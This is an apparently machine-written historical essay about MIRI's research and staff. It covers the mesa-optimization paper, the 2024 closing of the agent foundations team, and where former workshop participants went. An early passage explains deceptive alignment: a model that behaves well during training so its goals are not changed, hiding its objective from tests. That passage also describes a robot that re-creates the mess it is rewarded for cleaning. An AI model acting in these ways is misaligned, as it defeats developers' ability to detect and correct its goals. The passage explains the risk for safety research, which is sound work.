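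Training a neural network is a kind of search. A procedure adjusts the network's parameters, little by little, until its behavior scores well on an objective that the designers have chosen. Hubinger and colleagues consider what happens if this search finds a network that also searches, by comparing possible plans according to an objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". If θ stands for the parameters and π for a way of behaving, there are then two searches, one inside the other:

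Training chooses the θ that gives the highest expected value of O_base(π_θ).

The network with parameters θ chooses π_θ, the π that gives the highest expected value of O_mesa(π | θ).

The designers write O_base, the objective used in training, but they don't write the network's inner objective, O_mesa. Training rewards the network for its behavior, so it doesn't rule out any inner objective that leads to good behavior in the training situations. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two objectives agree inner alignment. Outer alignment is the older problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. A designer could solve outer alignment perfectly and still end up with a system that pursues a different objective.

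In one of their examples, designers train a robot to keep a room clean, but the robot acquires the goal of sweeping dusty floors. As long as dust arrives by itself, the two goals lead to the same behavior. If the robot later discovers that it can tip the dust back onto the floor, it will do so and sweep it up again. Evolution has already produced such a mismatch. It selected people for how many descendants they left, but people care about other things, and many use contraception.

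The most worrying possibility in the paper is deceptive alignment. Suppose a system cares about what happens after its training, understands that training will change its goals if it scores badly, and expects training to end. It then has a reason to behave exactly as its designers wish until training ends. More tests of the same kind would not expose it, because an honest system and a deceptive one would both produce good results. Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt in 2013 that tests on a weak system were like draws from a different barrel, and the paper described a specific way the barrel might change.

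The argument depends on whether training produces networks that search for plans to achieve a stored objective. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by what goes on inside it, and in 2019 researchers had little ability to check this in a large network. A network might also behave badly in new situations simply because it had learned a crude habit rather than a goal. The paper analyzed what could go wrong and when that would be more likely, but it included no experiment showing that it had happened.

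Even so, the paper reached readers whom MIRI's mathematical work had not. MIRI was delighted with the conversations and research that followed, and Garrabrant thought the paper was about as important as *Embedded Agency* in explaining the main difficulties. In his review of MIRI's published research for 2018, subsystem alignment was the only one of the four main areas where progress had matched his forecast, which was lower than his forecast for decision theory. MIRI had also withheld more of its research than he had expected, which lowered the scores for the other areas. "Inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment" have since become common terms in AI safety.

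The paper's subject probably explains most of this. Open Philanthropy's advisers had complained in 2016 that MIRI's research was unlikely to help if deep learning soon led to very powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues wrote about deep learning, and an engineer who trained neural networks could follow their paper without knowing any mathematical logic. They also published it in instalments on the AI Alignment Forum, where readers could argue with each part as it appeared.

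The programs deserve some credit for Hubinger's work on inner alignment, mainly for the time and company they gave him. Hubinger, who designed the functional programming language Coconut, was the kind of engineer MIRI was looking for. He might have found the problem without a summer in California, but the internship gave him ten weeks to work on it near Garrabrant. When MIRI hired him, he planned to continue working on inner alignment as part of Christiano's approach to training AI systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers had asked for this sort of work.

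## The closing of MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024

Most of the engineers MIRI recruited after 2017 came to work on its new, confidential research. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that this research had gone badly. Soares explained that he had wanted to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

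Soares also thought they had been moving too slowly, given how soon very powerful AI might arrive. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives. Some of the staff on the project left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to different experiments.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that MIRI was scaling back its newer research directions, which were separate from agent foundations. A MIRI employee later had to correct a reader who took this for a verdict on agent foundations. In the same month, MIRI chose two pieces of agent foundations research, infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of the year. Kosoy had developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, the former intern, and Cartesian frames was Garrabrant's theory. In the usual model, an agent and its environment exchange information through a fixed channel.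 Garrabrant instead treated the boundary between them as dependent on how one chooses to divide up a situation, which suits an agent that is part of its world. Demski had a new version of an argument that causal decision theory leads people to accept bets they are certain to lose, and he considered it a fairly large result.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its general views. It kept the agent foundations team at the same size but did not try to expand it. The fellows programs and recruitment workshops had ended, so MIRI was no longer bringing newcomers to the team. The research continued, with some interruptions as the team went remote and its membership changed. MIRI (2024) wrote that it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

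By 2023, Soares and Yudkowsky no longer regularly worked on technical research agendas of their own. When people concluded that MIRI had given up on research, staff replied that some of their colleagues were more hopeful and that MIRI would eagerly pursue a good idea if anyone had one. This was fair, but the agent foundations team depended on the support of Soares and Yudkowsky.

### The new strategy

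In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set out a strategy of seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, explaining the danger to a wide audience, and continuing some research. Policy and communication would probably come before research. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to a halt.

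Both changes had happened quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected. In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match people in all areas, and the median was nine years away. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had been the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and Bourgon had attended a United States Senate forum that opened with a question about the probability of doomsday.

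Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted the research because they believed that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt to align a superintelligence at all. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. On this view, more time would not necessarily make the existing team's work worthwhile.

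Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the strategy. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. She suggested that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators, alongside more experimental work.

The January strategy gave no sign that the team was about to close. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research staff. In the April newsletter, Stewart repeated that MIRI was "continuing to support" several technical research programs. The newsletter also announced a new team for technical governance, which studies how governments could enforce limits on AI, for example through safety standards. The new team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the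 year. Barnett had recently written a report with his colleague Jeremy Gillen, arguing that training powerful AI would lead to catastrophe by default unless somebody made fundamental advances. One could read the report as a case for halting AI development or for pursuing agent foundations research.

### The end of June

MIRI announced a few weeks in advance that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Garrabrant had been on the staff for eight and a half years. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had come to doubt that this kind of work could produce significant results in time. MIRI also discontinued MIRIx that year.

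MIRI's leaders had considered two ways of keeping a connection with the team. They could have changed the team's focus, perhaps along the lines Thiergart had suggested, or made it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity handles money and legal matters for a project that has no charity of its own, as MIRI already did for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Donations for the team would have gone only to the team, so MIRI would not have had to pay for research it no longer believed in. MIRI decided that parting made the most sense, but did not explain why it rejected fiscal sponsorship.

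Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding*, wrote that the discussions had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, so MIRI was probably already considering the team's future when it published the April newsletter. He wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, which was blunter than MIRI's own wording. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found a grant, so he asked readers to fund his research through monthly donations. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, which suggests that the decision did not reflect a general view at MIRI that his work was worthless.

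Demski also criticized how MIRI had done research. Years of secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he had never understood what was supposed to happen if the researchers came up with something good enough. He thought secrecy had slowed the work considerably, because researchers get less feedback when they can't show people their results. Some at MIRI believed the opposite. If he was right, MIRI's own secrecy caused part of the slowness that counted against its research, though agent foundations had published more than the newer programs.

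MIRI did not cite a lack of money as its reason for closing the team. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, after spending about $5.6 million that year. Earlier in the year, it had expected its reserves to fall below its usual minimum of two years' spending, and it did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for policy work. These concerns may have made its leaders more careful, but MIRI could have kept a small team with the reserves it had.

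### What is a pause for?

Several LessWrong readers thought the decision fitted badly with MIRI's strategy. One argued that the point of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time, so if somebody must eventually solve the problems of agent foundations, MIRI had every reason to keep the research going, at least through fiscal sponsorship. Even if the plan was to wait for children genetically enhanced for intelligence, the reader added, those children would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from. The reader also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would support themselves.

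Another reader reduced the argument to a product:

progress gained = years of delay × useful insights per year.

If nobody does useful research, even a long delay gains nothing. The formula alone doesn't determine where to spend the next dollar, since doubling the delay has the same effect as doubling the pace of useful research. But very few people worked on agent foundations, so losing a handful of experienced researchers could noticeably slow that research, while the money needed to keep them would pay for only a tiny part of a campaign for an international treaty.

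A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still paid for some alignment research and was open to more, including projects that would help only if a pause happened. The staff member said MIRI was glad that agent foundations research existed, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. The announcement had mentioned only the lack of time as its reason.

The difference matters because a shortage of time is a weak reason to stop research if one hopes for a pause that would give it more time. If governments halted AI development for 30 years, researchers could well finish even slow mathematical work. MIRI's decision makes more sense if its leaders thought a pause so unlikely that all their effort should go into obtaining one, or if they doubted that this research would succeed even with decades more to work on it. Soares and Yudkowsky's wish to enhance human intelligence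 first suggests the second reason.

The record partly supports the skeptics, since MIRI still had only partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle and no practical use for logical induction. If powerful AI was about nine years away, a program with this history was unlikely to produce a usable alignment method by then. But slow progress by a few people doesn't show that the problems are hopeless, particularly when MIRI had not tried to expand the team since 2020.

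One person who had drafted an open letter against the closing changed their mind after talking to the team. They still thought the research might be critical, especially if AI systems could soon speed it up, and that experienced people should be ready for that. But they decided the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in them, where they could raise their own money and choose their own problems, and were already helping them find a fiscal sponsor. The team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and another commenter thought it shouldn't try to, since a loose organization for individual researchers would be a better start. A third commenter pointed out that MIRI could now be more controversial in politics without hurting the researchers' chances of grants from people who disliked its campaign.

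By 2026 the two sides were closer than this dispute suggests. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group that includes several former members of MIRI's team. He conceded that their work, like most AI safety research, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and he generally prioritized delaying it. He still saw value in making gradual progress on what people would need to know. His position roughly combines MIRI's strategy with the research MIRI dropped, which seems more consistent than campaigning for more time while closing one of the few teams that could have used it.

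Another reader of the 2024 announcement had wanted a postmortem of the research. In late 2025 a MIRI employee gave a very short one after a skeptic asked which of MIRI's past projects had been worth the money. Speaking personally, the employee considered the agent foundations team an obviously good bet at the time, because it had produced a lot of good research and its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also defended an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, while admitting that it had led to essentially nothing. The skeptic had also asked for budgets, but the employee gave no figures. This is a friendly judgment from inside the organization, though it does acknowledge which work was unproductive.

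### Two names on the staff page

It isn't clear that everybody in agent foundations left. In May 2026, MIRI's staff page still listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under "Research", but no longer listed Garrabrant or Demski. The page had been updated since the closing. In a copy held by Longterm Wiki, a reference website, Eisenstat's portrait and apparently Fallenstein's come from a folder for November 2024, several months after the team's departure, and some other staff pictures date from 2026.

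The announcement had named only Garrabrant "and others", so Eisenstat and Fallenstein may have stayed in research posts outside the team. This would fit MIRI's repeated statements that it still supported some alignment research. The page may also have been slightly out of date about Eisenstat, since Gillen names him as a member of the new group, although he could have moved after May. The page gives only a one-word job title for each of them, which doesn't show what they were working on.

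Of the 21 staff listed on the page below the leadership, ten worked in communications, writing or outreach, and four had the title of technical governance researcher. At the end of 2019, by contrast, MIRI was about to reach 20 research staff.

### A fellowship for governance

MIRI started recruiting researchers through a short program again, but for its governance team. In December 2025, *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications for an eight-week program in the spring or summer of 2026. Fellows would be paid $1,200 for each 40-hour week, or $9,600 in all. They would spend the first week in Berkeley, with flights and housing paid, and could do the rest from home.

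During that first week, each fellow would choose a project from the team's list or design a related one, then spend seven weeks on it with the team's guidance. One suggested project was to find out which signals from a computer chip reveal that somebody is training an AI on it, even if they try to hide it. Others dealt with monitoring chip production during a halt, the American president's legal powers to stop AI development, and ways for distrustful countries to build confidence in an agreement before they could verify it.

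Finding full-time staff was one of the program's main goals, whereas it had been a secondary benefit of the summer fellows programs. Brewer and Barnett wanted people who already had experience in research or policy, cared deeply about existential risk, and could work alone for long stretches. They couldn't sponsor visas, so many of the foreign researchers MIRI used to fly to California would have had trouble taking part.

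Unlike visitors to the AIRCS workshops, governance fellows could read about possible projects before they applied. MIRI and the fellows would then have seven weeks of actual work to judge by, much as in MIRI's 2018 internships. But the list had no projects for someone who wanted to work on Löb's theorem or logical uncertainty.

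## Where the recruits were working by 2026

Between 2014 and 2017 MIRI hired ten full-time researchers who first came to it through a workshop, a study group or a visit. Three of them, Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Sam Eisenstat, were still listed on MIRI's staff page in May 2026. Three others had left by the end of 2017, and two left when MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024. MIRI does not seem to have announced when the remaining two left.

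| Researcher | First program | Started | Left | Post in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | Workshop, April 2013 | April 2014 | Still there in May 2026 | Research, MIRI |
| Nate Soares | Workshop, December 2013 | April 2014 | Still there in May 2026 | President, MIRI |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshop, April 2013 | March 2015 | By July 2017 | Unknown |
| Jessica Taylor | Workshop, April 2013 | August 2015 | By July 2017 | Unknown |
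| Andrew Critch | Workshop, April 2013 | September 2015 | On leave by July 2017, at UC Berkeley by November | Unknown |
| Scott Garrabrant | Study group, April 2014 | December 2015 | June 2024 | Unknown |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Workshop, November 2012 | April 2017 | By May 2026 | Unknown |
| Sam Eisenstat | Study group, by February 2015 | April 2017 | Still listed in May 2026 | Research, MIRI; also named in Gillen's new group |
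| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Visit, 2014 | June 2017 | By May 2026 | Unknown |
| Abram Demski | Workshop, July 2013 | By July 2017 | June 2024 | Unknown |

The table leaves out the engineers MIRI hired from 2017 to 2019, and Mihály Bárász, who agreed to join but apparently never started. The dates for 2015 come from the review MIRI published in 2016. *Our Team*, an older MIRI staff page, gives Benson-Tilsen's starting date and still lists him, but not Herreshoff. MIRI described the list as incomplete, so it doesn't establish when Herreshoff left.

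The median time between first workshop and hiring was more than two years for the ten recruits, though Soares was hired after four months and Fallenstein after a year. Herreshoff, who had two honorable mentions in the Putnam, the leading university mathematics competition, attended MIRI's first workshop in 2012. He was still a software engineer at Google when MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired him. The workshops of 2012 and 2013 had led to two hires by the end of 2014 and seven by the summer of 2017.

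LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch all first came in April 2013, and they stopped working at MIRI within a few months of one another. *AI Watch*, Issa Rice's index of people and organizations in AI safety, links only these three and Yudkowsky to MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI scaled back that agenda in July 2017 because Taylor and LaVictoire were leaving and Critch was on leave.

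MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also linked its new priorities to the arrival of Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski, whose interests were closer to agent foundations. So the departures of 2017 mainly hurt the machine learning work, and are weak evidence about whether workshops produced people who would stick with agent foundations, since Taylor and her colleagues had partly moved on to other problems before they left.

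Three of the ten stayed on MIRI's staff. Fewer are known to have stayed in agent foundations. Eisenstat did, in the group Jeremy Gillen announced in 2026, and Garrabrant and Demski intended to continue when they left MIRI. Fallenstein may have, but MIRI does not publish what she works on. Counting AI alignment of any kind adds Soares, as well as Critch, whom Rice lists at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The total is then at least five of the ten, or six with Fallenstein.

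### Why Taylor and Demski left

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor recalled finishing a master's degree at Stanford with offers to do machine learning research at Google and alignment research at MIRI. She chose MIRI, which paid less, because she thought alignment was probably much more important and because the people around MIRI cared about getting the right answer to abstract questions. She had reached several of the ideas in the Sequences on her own, including the view that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

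At first Taylor found the research "very fun". She counted reflective oracles and logical induction among the best work she had done, and many of her later friends came from MIRI and LessWrong. In 2017, MIRI's leaders began to expect human-level AI sooner, and its research became much more secret. According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question would force a colleague with a secret project to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar ones in touch.

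She disagreed with the leadership about how soon AI would arrive and how much people could safely say about it. Someone discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would be developed, on the theory that serious public discussion would bring it closer. She also felt pressure to believe that a few people around MIRI had to solve the problem because nobody else was really trying. Her account doesn't single out secrecy, or anything else, as the reason she left. But a researcher who had come for the conversations would have lost a good deal when colleagues could no longer ask about each other's work.

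Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood him in several places. She had written that he often spoke of needing a plan for the whole future, for example one in which a limited AI designs the nanotechnology to copy a human mind onto a computer. He said that plan was only his best concrete idea at the time and that he had no great confidence in it. He also said that he wanted every group building advanced AI to think in such detail, and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. He remembered their conversations before she left as full of such misunderstandings. He did not dispute her description of the rule about secret projects.

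He also praised her research, in particular quantilizers, a proposal for AI systems that don't push too hard for a high score. A maximizer takes whichever action scores highest, even if it is something bizarre that no person would have considered. A quantilizer starts with the actions a person might plausibly take and the probability of each. It then chooses among the best-scoring ones, which together make up a fraction q of the total probability, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the original actions would cause an average harm of h, then

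expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ h / q.

With q at one tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the person's ordinary behavior, even if the score ignores harm entirely. The guarantee is only useful if that behavior is already quite safe, since ten times a small risk of catastrophe may still be too much.

A commenter on this exchange thought MIRI's trouble was that it could not decide between research and advocacy. The commenter imagined a libertarian campaign group whose honest economists find that some taxes might do good but hesitate to tell their boss. Similarly, a group that campaigns about AI wants everyone to believe the problem is extremely difficult, while a researcher needs to keep asking whether some part of it might be easy. Another reader objected that MIRI had hardly said anything in public for four years and so could not be an advocacy organization. That objection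 was fair in 2021 but would not hold for MIRI after 2024, though by then most of the researchers who would have faced the conflict had left.

Kosoy, whose research MIRI was funding, sympathized with Taylor but thought the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were probably acting in good faith. Taylor thanked Soares for his reply, linked to it from her post, and said she was glad to have worked with him. She did not regret the choice she had made after Stanford, and saw no reason to think Google or a university would have been better for her career or her thinking.

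Demski did not choose to leave MIRI. By August 2024 he had decided to stop worrying about money for a while and get back to research. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding* that he would much rather "get money directly from a bunch of people who think my work is good" than keep justifying his work in grant applications. MIRI shared his post in its *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

Earning a living from donations was not easy. The highest monthly tier he offered had been $50, and at that level a $100,000 salary would take 167 donors. One reader told him to add tiers of up to $10,000 a month, because donors tend to choose the highest option they see. Somebody promptly signed up for $500. Another reader suggested adding a page on the funding website Manifund so that American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes.

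Demski's research plan had not changed much. He called it the tiling agents program, after the problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had written about in 2013. When a reader asked whether "tiling" just meant accurate copying, he answered that an agent could change nearly everything about itself as long as it preserved certain properties, such as the ones that keep it safe. As with the Löbian obstacle, the hard part is trust, not copying. He wanted to apply the theory to people as well, because a person deciding whether to rely on an advanced AI is in much the same position as an AI deciding whether to build a successor.

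Kosoy was better protected than Demski when MIRI changed course. Her May 2024 profile named two supporters, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Demski had been a MIRI employee for seven years and had to replace that income all at once.

### Sixty-seven guests

Most of the people who came to the workshops never worked for MIRI. MIRI published the names of 32 participants from July to December 2013, not counting Yudkowsky, and 40 outside participants from 2015. Five people attended in both periods, making 67 in all. This total excludes Taylor and Jacob Steinhardt, who in 2013 attended only in April.

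Twenty-one of the 67 appear in Rice's list of people with two or more affiliations. MIRI's pages show what happened to four others: Soares, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Demski. Rice last updated *AI Watch* in June 2024, and about two thirds of the positions in it have no end date, so an old job can look the same as a current one. The table therefore sorts people by the work they are known to have done at some point. An asterisk marks those who had contributed to these problems before their first workshop.

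| Work | People | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 4 | Demski\*, Eisenstat, Garrabrant\*, Kosoy |
| MIRI, in management or on an unstated subject | 2 | Fallenstein\*, Soares |
| Other AI safety organizations or AI companies | 12 | Armstrong\*, Christiano\*, Critch, Dewey, Evans, Hilton, Krakovna, Kramár, Leike, Stiennon, Stuhlmüller, Yuan |
| Other AI research | 1 | Steunebrink |
| Mathematics | 1 | Sawin |
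| Unknown | 47 | Among them Dai\*, Drescher\*, Herreshoff\*, LaVictoire\* and Slepnev\* |

"Unknown" means only that neither MIRI's pages nor Rice's list shows what the person went on to do. Many of the 47 probably have a university page that shows their current work. Thirty-one were at universities or research institutes when they came, and most of those probably still are. Ten worked for companies. Some of the 47 must also have gone into work unrelated to AI or mathematics, which an index of AI safety is unlikely to list.

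Of the 20 people whose later work is known, 18 worked in AI safety or at a company that builds AI. That proportion is not representative, because Rice was looking for such people. The proper denominator is 67, which gives about 27 percent. That figure is more likely to be too low than too high, though it includes people who were already in the field. A job at an AI company is not necessarily a job in safety, and *AI Watch* lists 363 people at OpenAI regardless of their role.

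The evidence for 2026 is even thinner. Only four of the 67 are known to have held particular posts that year. Soares, Fallenstein and Eisenstat were at MIRI, and Kosoy was at her own small laboratory. Of these, Eisenstat and Kosoy were definitely working on agent foundations. Demski and Garrabrant may well have been too, but the last firm evidence about them is from 2024.

How often people came seems to matter. The 18 include six of the nine people who had already been to a MIRI workshop before July 2013, six of the 23 who first came between July and December 2013, and six of the 35 who first came in 2015. The first group had by far the highest share, but it included Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and others who already knew the subject. Newcomers who came for a week in 2013 went on to a career in the field somewhat more often than those who came for three days in 2015. With only six people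 from each group among the 18, the difference could easily be chance. MIRI also had more unusual candidates to choose from in 2013, because it had barely started looking.

Seven of the people marked as unknown, not counting those MIRI hired, stayed interested enough to return for a workshop in 2016 or 2017. Cameron Freer, who had come from MIT in 2013, attended two machine learning workshops after moving to industry. Wei Dai was still independent when he attended a workshop in November 2017, seven years after MIRI's first decision theory workshop. He never joined the staff, but he stayed in contact with the field for longer than many of MIRI's employees.

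### Four careers

Jan Leike was at the University of Freiburg when he attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013. By June 2015, when he attended an introductory workshop, he was at the Australian National University and belonged to the Canberra study group. The Future of Humanity Institute later hired him for its new center on AI strategy. *AI Watch* also lists him at Google DeepMind.

There he worked on recursive reward modeling. In ordinary reward modeling, people judge examples of an AI's behavior, and a second program learns from their judgments what to reward. This fails when the task is too complicated for people to judge, such as reviewing a very long computer program. The recursive version first trains AI assistants on easier tasks, then has them help people judge harder ones. Rice links six people to this agenda. Two of them, Leike and Tom Everitt, had been in the Canberra group,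 where they studied idealized agents that know all the consequences of their actions. Recursive reward modeling is for systems that people can train, but the worry about rewarding the wrong thing is much the same.

Jacob Hilton also came to Oxford in 2013, and he returned in May 2015, by then at the University of Leeds, for a workshop on logical uncertainty. *AI Watch* lists both him and Christiano at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical and experimental work on alignment. Lawrence Chan, whom Rice also lists at the Alignment Research Center, attended MIRI's workshop for interns in 2018. The workshops may have helped other organizations find people who already knew one another, which would not show up in MIRI's counts of its hires. But Berkeley's AI safety community was small enough that these three could easily have met some other way.

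Victoria Krakovna is a different case because MIRI's workshops cannot have recruited her to AI safety. She had already co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which started in spring 2014, when she attended her first MIRI workshop in June 2015 while at Harvard. She returned in 2016 for a workshop on machine learning. MIRI later listed her among its advisers, as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The workshops could still have given her a better idea of one part of the field, and they gave MIRI a knowledgeable contact at a leading AI company.

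Will Sawin, then a mathematician at Princeton, attended the July and December 2013 workshops. In July he and other participants proved that one way of learning mathematics by induction goes wrong. *AI Watch* lists him at only two institutions, Princeton and the Institute for Theoretical Studies at ETH Zurich, so he seems to have remained a mathematician. His visits probably cost MIRI little and were useful to it. Muehlhauser had hoped in 2013 that mathematicians would work on MIRI's problems whether or not they cared about AI, and Sawin did for a while. He had no obvious reason to continue, since mathematics offered him plenty of good problems and jobs.

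Leike, Hilton and Krakovna all ended up closer to machine learning than to logic, as did other recruits. Rice names the people behind 11 AI safety research agendas, nine of which involve at least one person who attended a MIRI workshop between 2012 and 2015. Only two of the nine, embedded agency and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, belong to agent foundations.

Christiano is connected with two of the others, iterated amplification and debate. In iterated amplification, a person works with several copies of an AI to answer questions that neither could answer alone, and the next AI learns to imitate the whole team. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who came in September 2013, worked on factored cognition at the nonprofit Ought. Factored cognition is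 the study of how far one can get by splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for helpers who each see only their own piece. Amplification depends on how well this works, because the person has to divide the work among the copies.

Nine out of 11 is a high share, but it is much less impressive than it looks. Rice's list of agendas is short and leaves out much of the field, and several of the nine depend on people like Christiano and Armstrong, whom MIRI invited because they were already doing good work. The list does suggest that MIRI was good at spotting people who would develop their own approaches to alignment, though most of them didn't adopt MIRI's.

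### Teaching the next newcomers

Some former participants have since taught newcomers. Kosoy is the clearest case in agent foundations. She has mentored through MATS, and in 2025 she asked whether people would be interested in a program devoted to her own agenda. A mentor can follow a project for far longer than the three days of an introductory workshop, but Kosoy had to fit mentoring around running a laboratory and finishing a doctorate.

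Linda Linsefors, a MIRI intern in 2018, is listed in *AI Watch* under AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in teams on research projects. The camp covers AI safety in general, so someone who wants to study Löb's theorem there has to find a project leader interested in it.

Demski planned to teach more informally. After leaving MIRI he began opening some of his research video calls to the public, and he thought the first ones had gone well. A beginner who joins one can hear how a researcher thinks about an unsolved problem, including the ideas that don't work. Demski also wanted to write more for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and perhaps publish academic papers, though he warned that a future employer might not agree to this. He still believed that some research should stay private, mainly work that could make AI more dangerous.
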